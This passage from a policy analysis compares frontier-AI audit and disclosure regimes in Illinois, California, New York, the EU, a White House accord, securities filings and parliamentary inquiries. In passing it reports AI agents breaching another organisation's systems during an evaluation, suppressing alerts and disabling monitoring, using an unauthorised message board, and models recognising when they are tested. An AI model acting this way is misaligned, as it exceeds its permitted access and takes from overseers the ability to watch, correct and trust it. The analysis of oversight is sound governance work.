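Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must explain them as far as it safely can. The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted version. Another section exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but the Act doesn't specify how. The Act doesn't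 require the auditor to report to the directors.

The Act doesn't require a company to fix the faults an auditor finds. The attorney general can sue a developer that has broken its own framework, but Wilson Sonsini notes that nobody else can sue under the Act. The maximum penalty for breaking the framework or skipping the audit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit costs about $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved.

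The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audit with audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. Illinois could have borrowed more from that law. Under the EU law, a platform that gets anything less than a clean opinion has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The auditor also can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit.

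The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, the public might not see the first report until well after that date.

### California registers auditors first

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. Ramos reports that his office called them the nation's first standards for independent third-party audits of AI. Illinois was the first state to require an audit, but it did not settle who is fit to do one. California has started by addressing that question.

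Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. The agency must set up the system by 1 January 2028, and working groups will advise on standards. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), each organisation must report annually to the agency and the Legislature. The digest lists no duty for developers to hire these organisations.

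AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The minimum standards in an earlier version would have applied to audits done under other state laws, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If the final law limits the standards to those audits, they will have little effect on frontier developers for now, because SB 53, California's main law on these developers, requires disclosure but no audit.

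The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as "premature". Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber's representative argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that a register without them would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, replied that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could earn similar confidence for AI. The Chamber is right that a state listing can make a poor auditor look respectable, but the solution is to write standards, which SB 813's working groups are meant to help with, rather than to leave auditors unregistered.

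An earlier version of SB 813, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier. The digest of the final law contains no such protection.

### What New York took out

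Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act into line with California's SB 53.

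New York's final AI safety law omits the third-party audits that earlier drafts required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When it releases a model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could probably comply by writing that it seldom uses them. If it promises outside tests in its framework and breaks that promise, New York's attorney general can seek a penalty.

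The amendments also removed a rule in the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and can consider extra reporting or publication requirements. It might require developers to publish the reports of any outside assessors they use, but the Act doesn't clearly let the office order an audit.

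### Europe's inspectors

The EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, reduce that risk, secure the models and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an annual audit. The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the details. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies.

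Signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the risk assessment before launch. A company is exempt if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few assessors in the field, companies may use this second exemption often, and the Commission should check how hard they searched.

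The Commission's own powers are stronger than any in the American laws. Its AI Office can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to establish compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, which prevents the developer from choosing lenient ones. It can also require access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a developer solely for refusing access.

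If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine for a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million, hundreds of times what Illinois could impose for one violation. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could fine these developers from 2 August 2026.

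The Act's main gap is internal use. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so they probably wouldn't cover a model that staff in California use only for research. Illinois requires developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and requires auditors to check that developers follow them. Osprey's developer could delay a European inspection by launching everywhere else first, but it would still have duties in Illinois.

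### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It is a voluntary agreement, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative outlet, quotes the four commitments at length. Each company will:

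- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses the same controls;
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee this work, receive the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes what they find.

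On paper, the accord is better than Illinois law in one respect, because the outside report has to reach directors who are responsible for acting on it. It also covers training. But it doesn't state that the committee can stop a model, and none of the four commitments requires publishing anything. The accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also so broad that a company could hire a team to attack its filters for three weeks and claim to have met its commitment, even if nobody had looked at how the company makes decisions.

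Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed terms with embedded evaluators since the signing, but both had promised to do so before it, so the accord probably had little to do with it. Anthropic's safety and risk committee seems to fit the fourth commitment. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may not, because it belongs to the foundation, and the accord seems to refer to the company's own board. Mark Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step", but a committee at Meta or xAI could not be very independent while he and Elon Musk control its members' seats.

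The accord sets no penalty for signatories that break it. A signatory that lies about its compliance might still be penalised under state law, since both Illinois and New York forbid materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

### Following a framework and having a good one

Cooley says the Illinois law goes from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work as intended. The accord's auditors check much the same thing. In both cases the company decides what its processes are meant to achieve, and it may set those aims too low.

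Suppose Osprey's developer promises in its framework to act if a model can break into a well-defended system within an hour. Osprey takes three hours, so the developer does nothing. An Illinois auditor would read the logs, confirm the time and report that the company had complied. The threshold is bad, because a hospital is no better off if its network fails after three hours instead of one. But the Act lets the developer choose its own thresholds, and requires it to describe how it defines them.

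A rival promises to stop training after any successful break-in, and once takes two days to stop. Its auditor has to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could sue. The rival therefore gets a worse audit than the first company, despite being more careful.

Developers can avoid this problem by promising less. The Illinois Act allows a company to weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI already has an enforceable framework that leaves out its commitment to stop developing models at the Critical level. Once audits begin in 2028, other companies will have a similar reason to move their strictest promises into documents that no auditor checks.

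Legislators had reasons to require only compliance audits. There is no agreement on safe thresholds for AI, and any number written into a statute in 2026 might prove wrong by 2028. A compliance audit can still catch a company that ignores its own rules, and publishing the framework lets outsiders criticise a weak one. The Act also requires auditors to assess internal controls in detail, and nothing forbids them from adding that a threshold is too high, although a developer that dislikes such remarks can hire a different auditor the following year.

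The EU comes closest to judging whether a framework is good enough. At least once a year, signatories of the Code must assess whether they have followed their frameworks and whether those frameworks are still adequate. They do this themselves, but the Commission can reject their conclusions because the law requires them to reduce systemic risk, not just follow their frameworks. This power will have little effect unless the AI Office has staff who can challenge a developer's scientists on technical matters such as cyber tests.

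### One national rule or several

Developers have long asked for a single federal law. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to relieve companies of the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic also prefers federal rules, though it endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 because it thought Congress would be too slow. One argument for a federal law is that it would simplify compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a developer has 72 hours to report an incident in Illinois and New York but 15 days in California, so lawyers have to track several deadlines during an emergency. Another is that the federal government is better equipped to oversee AI, since it has the intelligence agencies and most of the testing expertise.

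Frontier developers have less reason than most AI companies to complain about conflicting state rules. The laws of California, Illinois and New York are so alike that they amount to a de facto national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That could change if ten states each required their own audit, because the few hundred people able to do these audits would spend much of their time repeating the same work.

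Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must list federal rules that match its own on incident reporting, reduction of catastrophic risk and independent audits. A developer that follows a listed rule counts as complying with the corresponding Illinois requirements. The White House accord would almost certainly not qualify, because it has no rules on reporting incidents and contains much less on audits than the Illinois law.

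Congress could override the state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges. Companies can also sue. That same month, xAI challenged a different California law, on disclosing training data, arguing partly that it forced the company to speak. A developer might make the same argument against having to publish an audit report.

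Some members of Congress want to regulate audits federally rather than abolish them. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the federal government would license and oversee the verification organisations that large developers hire (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, according to the same source. Two of the draft's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have since introduced a House bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Federal licensing would provide the oversight of auditors that Illinois lacks, but developers would still choose among the licensed firms.

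Critics suspect that calls for uniformity are a way to weaken rules, and there is some evidence for this in New York. When the state aligned its law with California's, it gave up its ban on unreasonably risky releases and most of its fines. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state Assembly. This doesn't prove that lobbying changed Hochul's mind, and her objection to vague wording was reasonable. The industry is also divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

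Companies may have more influence over the standards than over the statutes. Under the accord, the signatories will meet to "establish standards and best practices". Illinois auditors must follow best practices, and the frameworks they audit must describe how a developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If nobody else has written detailed standards by 2028, the six companies could be audited in Illinois against standards they wrote themselves. California's working groups could produce an alternative, but their deadline is the day the Illinois audits begin.

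## Reports to the public, officials and parliaments

Compulsory audits of frontier developers will begin in Illinois in 2028. For now, outsiders rely mainly on what the companies report, either voluntarily or because a law, an agreement or a parliamentary committee requires it.

### When a report constrains a decision

A report can influence managers before anyone reads it, because managers who know they will have to describe a decision have a reason to make one they can defend. For this to work, the report must be specific, comparable with earlier reports and open to checking, and someone who can act on it must read it.

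A published statement that Osprey's developer "tested the model extensively and applied strong safeguards" would be consistent with almost any decision. Suppose the developer instead had to report that Osprey broke into 14 of 20 test systems, compared with three for its predecessor, that the safety committee voted three to one on 4 March to allow internal use, and that an outside team holds the logs. Managers could then hide a bad result only by lying about a number that somebody else can check. Even this report would change little if its only readers were customers eager to use the model.

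Routine documents are useful for comparison because companies answer the same questions every year. American nonprofits state their mission on an annual tax form. OpenAI's mission statement for 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity", but its form for 2024 left out "safely". A scholar of nonprofit accountability pointed this out in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. The omission doesn't prove that anyone took more risks. The form also came out in November 2025, almost a year after the period it covered. In WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf cautions that such forms were not designed to show whether OpenAI's products serve its mission.

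The main channels differ in who can check a report and what they can do about it:

| Channel | What it covers | Who can check it | What can a reader do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Tests and safeguards for one model | Evaluators the developer admits | Criticise it or stop buying |
| Frameworks and model reports under California's SB 53 | The developer's promises and summaries of its risk assessments | Anyone can see whether a promised document exists | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
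| Incident reports under SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State officials | Officials can warn others or investigate |
| Private disclosure to an attorney general | Whatever the official asks about | The official, using subpoenas | Sue |
| Securities filings | Risks that matter to investors | Underwriters and lawyers, and later the courts | Investors can sue over their losses |

### System cards and California's SB 53

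Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and its safeguards. These cards can be long and specific, but developers choose the tests and may change them for the next model, which makes the results hard to compare. Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model met the company's published Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Readers could check the announcement against the threshold, but they had to trust the test results and had little time to respond before the release.

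SB 53, the California law that protects some whistleblowers, also makes some reporting compulsory. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
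- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

Because the promises are public, outsiders can notice when a company fails to keep one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The complaint says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. The group needed no inside source to make this accusation, but it is unproven, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty.

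The incident rule is weaker because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and happened during an evaluation, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the company had nothing to report. However, the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, so the exception for tests of deception may not apply. A better rule would cover any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt.

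From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of these incidents without identifying the companies. Readers may learn from it whether incidents are becoming more common, but they cannot use it to compare developers.

### What California's attorney general could find out

An attorney general can keep a company's secrets and can also sue it, so most objections to disclosure should not apply to private reports to an attorney general. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepted OpenAI's restructuring, he said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

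Less than a year later, Bonta had to demand information from OpenAI. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is supposed to oversee the company. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

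The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes Bonta's complaint, which says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen messages to outsiders, with parts blacked out. Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and published detailed reports. No court has tested either account. If Bonta's is right, the official with some of the strongest legal powers over OpenAI knew little beyond what was already public seven weeks after his September subpoena.

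The lawsuit may also affect what developers choose to publish. Bonta alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. A company that could be sued for a false assurance has good reason to check its claims before making them. But he also cites OpenAI's own admissions, including, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its disclosure in October that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that it is safer to admit less. This is a good argument for making such reports compulsory, so that staying silent also carries a penalty.

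On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

### What Anthropic told investors

A registration statement carries more legal risk than a system card. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement without proving intent to deceive. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews the filing but doesn't vouch for its accuracy, and the cover of Anthropic's statement carries a notice to that effect.

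Anthropic gave investors plenty of warnings. Its risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, while SpaceX had needed only 38. Press accounts of the public filing and an earlier draft describe these admissions:

- Models may recognise that the company is evaluating them, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety (Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).
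- Some abilities may come to light only after release, so the company might have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense" (The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).
- Anthropic makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and it may fail to identify abilities it should restrict (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).
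- A serious incident at another developer could damage Anthropic's business too (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

Investors learned much less about what safety costs. In the draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear, but did not disclose how much it spent. It had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. That figure excludes the computing power used to serve customers, and a single week cannot show whether the share is rising or falling. An annual figure that defined safety work would be much more useful.

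Perhaps most revealingly, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that it cannot stay at the frontier without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. A director deciding whether to delay a model can see that doing so would put revenue and the company's place at the frontier at risk. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is plausible because the company needs buyers for its offering, though it also disclosed a delay to its next training run.

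The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor measure of their candour. Lawyers write them partly to protect the company, and a warning that almost anything could go wrong is of little use to investors. A federal appeals court set a limit on such warnings in 2021, when it let investors sue Alphabet for leaving its general security warnings unchanged after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Developers therefore have a reason to disclose incidents that have already happened, instead of warning only that such incidents could happen.

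Securities law protects people who lose money on shares. If one of Anthropic's models contributed to an attack on a hospital but the share price did not fall, stockholders would have no losses to sue over, and the patients could not sue under these rules. Disclosure to investors can also come late. Anthropic (2026) sent the SEC its first draft confidentially on 1 June, nearly five months before the public version appeared. Now that its shares are listed, it must file quarterly and annual reports, which will make comparisons easier. OpenAI is not yet listed, so it has no such duty.

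### OpenAI's missing mission report

Delaware makes a public benefit corporation report on its public benefit only once every two years, and only to its stockholders, unless its own rules require more. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires the company to publish a report every year showing its progress towards its mission.

In September 2026, nearly a year after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain wrote that the first mission report was due soon. The report does not seem to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's post of 18 November describes how the company manages risk, but it isn't the mission report and contains little about the SSC.

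Not For Private Gain set out what it wanted the report to cover. Its questions about the committee show how much the public still doesn't know:

| What critics asked OpenAI to disclose | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | No definition |
| When and why the SSC delayed models | Two formal delays, without dates or reasons |
| What part it played before the Hugging Face attack | Only that it oversees the later investigation |
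| Whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon | No account of any review |
| What money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology it has | No known staff for overseeing the company |

Critics also wanted figures on the committee's resources that readers could compare from year to year. They asked how directors handle conflicts between their duties to the two boards, and whether the foundation's board has its own lawyer. OpenAI could answer nearly all these questions without helping an attacker. A report that described the committee only as "providing oversight" would give the attorneys general nothing to check.

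### Parliamentary hearings

A parliamentary committee can question a company in public and follow up an evasive answer immediately. An Australian inquiry into OpenAI's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, took testimony on 6 October 2026. A week earlier, Wang and Soni had listed incidents that had brought AI developers under scrutiny, including a report that an OpenAI model had breached Australia's health-system database.

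Committees examining a breach by a company's AI agents should establish when the agents gained access, when the company discovered it and when it told the victim. They can then judge the company's monitoring by how long discovery took, and its candour by how soon it told the victim afterwards. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's main failure was in monitoring, since it took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible but then disclosed this within two days.

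Either house of the Australian Parliament can authorise a committee to summon witnesses and demand documents. Someone who refuses, or knowingly gives false evidence, may be in contempt. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, the house can then jail a person for up to six months or fine a company up to A$25,000. That fine would be trivial for OpenAI, and Australia cannot easily enforce a summons against an executive who stays in San Francisco. A committee has more power over people who are in the country. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg declined to appear before a British parliamentary committee investigating Facebook, but the committee obtained internal Facebook documents from an American businessman by ordering him to hand them over while he was visiting London.

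Publicity can be a heavier penalty than a fine. The Australian phone company Optus had a national outage in November 2023. Its chief executive appeared before a Senate committee nine days later and resigned the following Monday. She told the senators that 228 emergency calls had failed, but a year later the communications regulator found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach the emergency line. The senators couldn't check her figure when she gave it. A committee asking how many systems an AI agent had entered would have the same problem.

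The US Senate can enforce its subpoenas through the courts, but this takes time. In 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising site, for records of how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. The chief executive refused and stayed away from a hearing. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The subcommittee's report, published in January 2017, used internal documents to show that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that a person in an advert was a child, then published the advert. The company closed its American adult section as the report came out. The inquiry succeeded, but its report came 15 months after the subpoena, and a frontier developer might release several models in that time.

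Congressional committees also choose their own subjects. The *OpenAI Report Card* mentions the House Oversight Committee's investigation of OpenAI, which concerns Sam Altman's investments in companies that do business with the company. These conflicts are worth investigating, but a committee that spends its hearings on them may never ask who approved a training run.

These inquiries differ from the regular scrutiny of British public bodies, in which MPs can work from an auditor's report every year and expect a written reply. A committee normally summons a company after something has gone wrong, and relies on whatever documents it can get. The company can ignore the committee's report unless legislators pass a law.

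### Outside scorecards

A scorecard turns scattered disclosures into something an ordinary reader can compare. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven experts assigned grades, and the institute averaged them:

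| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index's reviewers can verify that a safety framework exists and who may override it. They recommended, for example, that OpenAI stop letting its leadership overrule the Safety Advisory Group, a problem they could find by reading the framework. The index is also fairly easy to compare over time, because 35 of its indicators come from the previous edition.

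The institute's reviewers work from publications and survey answers, so they cannot see whether a company's staff follow its documents. OpenAI came top for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. By that date, OpenAI's agents had been using an unauthorised message board for three weeks and one of its teams had noticed, but the reviewers could not have known this from their sources.

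The companies' grades also depend partly on whether they answered the institute's own survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could disagree with that statement and still have good controls. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether reviewers broadly agreed on a C or were widely split. The index is useful for finding out which companies have published little, but a high grade is weak evidence that a company is safe.

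### What should stay secret

Developers have good security reasons to withhold some information. A report explaining which attacks get past Osprey's filters would help criminals until someone fixed the filters. Details of weaknesses in monitoring could also end up in the training data of future models, which might then learn to evade the monitoring. Rivals could copy training methods described in a report, though protecting a commercial advantage is a weaker reason for secrecy than preventing an attack.

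Most of what critics want to know is less sensitive. A company can publish the date of a committee's vote, the number of serious incidents and the name of the body that approved a restart without revealing how to attack anything. It could send the technical details to officials with security clearance, who would need the authority to ask further questions. SB 53 partly supports this approach by letting developers redact what they publish and exempting incident reports from public records requests.

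Confidential reporting has its own risks. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was well informed, but most of its members wanted reactors built faster. The officials who read AI developers' reports should therefore not be trying to promote the industry or buy its products. They also need staff who can recognise a weak test, and a state emergency office may not have any.

The public still needs a way to judge whether this private scrutiny works. Officials could publish a short annual statement on whether each company reported on time, whether it answered their questions, and whether its redactions hid anything that would change a reader's conclusions. METR has already assessed the redactions in one of Anthropic's risk reports this way, but only because Anthropic chose to show it the unredacted text.

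## Why public-body controls fit commercial developers badly

British public bodies go through a yearly routine of audit, hearing and written reply. Governments designed it for organisations that change slowly, rely on public funding, have few rivals and operate in one country. Frontier developers differ in all four ways, and each difference weakens a different control.

### Annual audits of fast-changing models

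METR tracks progress by estimating the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. On METR's earlier trend, this length doubled about every four months, so it would grow about eightfold between annual audits.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new doubling time is about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The task lengths were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either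 direction.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the group counted 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. That count predates the releases of November 2026. After those releases, several models were almost level at the top of another index, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

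| Measure | Pace | Change between annual audits |
|---|---|---|
| Task length, earlier trend | Doubles every 4 months | 8 times as long |
| Task length, November 2026 | Doubles every 3.6 months | About 10 times as long |
| The same, if the pace is 10% out | Doubles every 3.2–4 months | 8–13 times as long |
| Leader on Epoch's index | Changes about every 7 weeks | About 7 changes |

An auditor of one company would miss fewer than seven new models, because most changes of leader involve somebody else's model.

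All these figures measure capability, which is a poor guide to danger. A model can get much better at long accounting jobs without becoming a better hacker, and a model that hasn't improved at all becomes more dangerous when somebody connects it to the internet. The tests may also overstate what models can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that in real research work models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on general capability scores were 33 to 41 times longer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

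Even so, a lot can change in a year, and this weakens the annual audit more than any other public control. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra reviews after training runs, releases and incidents, which would tie audits to events as well as the calendar. How often auditors returned would depend on the trigger. If they returned each time task length doubled, they would make more than three visits a year. At 11 weeks per visit, the length of METR's recent investigation at Anthropic, they would spend about 37 weeks of the year auditing. If they waited for task length to quadruple, they would return about every seven months, and less change would still go unexamined between visits than with an annual audit.

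A better trigger would be a score on a test of one dangerous capability, or a decision to give a model new tools or a new internal use. Osprey would have set off the first trigger the day its engineers found it could write working attacks, even if its general scores had barely moved.

Managers run most of these tests, though, and could delay an awkward one or may dispute its result. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from its November report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the company's safety framework. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's own estimate ranged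 from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR's figure on Anthropic's own index, 1.9 times, was higher than the company's published 1.7 because METR included unreleased Anthropic models. A trigger that applied only to public models would miss this kind of evidence.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the law should require developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research. That would help outsiders see when an audit is due. A fixed annual audit would still cover developers that report no signs that would trigger an audit.

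### Investors and staff without votes

The Treasury controls a British public body partly by controlling its money. A commercial developer gets its money from investors who want it to grow. Anthropic's listing and a simultaneous private share sale raised $107.3 billion before the banks bought extra shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). Of this, $26 billion came from the private sale of non-voting shares to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing power.

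Suppliers hardly need votes to influence a developer's decisions. Anthropic had committed itself to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months of 30 September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so a year's computing bills would take all of it. A director who proposes holding back a major model for six months knows this without any pressure from Nvidia. However, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing, enough to cover those bills for nearly two years. The company can afford a delay of weeks or months, but an indefinite halt would be much harder because most of the commitments fall due later.

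Employees also have a financial stake. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the listing was likely to make thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper. An engineer with $5 million of stock would lose $500,000 if a delay lowered the price by 10%. Staff can also put pressure on a board by threatening to leave, as most of OpenAI's did in November 2023 before its directors reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Such pressure could also favour caution, if enough researchers refused to work on a model they thought reckless.

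Developers have mostly responded by limiting investors' votes. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also told investors it had passed up image and video generation to save computing power for research and safety. Disclosures like this make it harder for investors to complain later, but developers still have to pay their bills. A developer could negotiate supply contracts that let it postpone payments while its safety committee has a model on hold. It could also copy British banks, which must defer part of senior staff's bonuses for several years and can cancel that part if the risks turn out badly. Suppliers would charge for the option to postpone payments, and recruits might prefer a rival that doesn't defer bonuses.

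### When rivals carry on

Competition weakens the power of a commercial developer's board to stop an experiment, because a competitor may be about to run the same one. A minister who stops a public laboratory's experiment does not usually face this problem.

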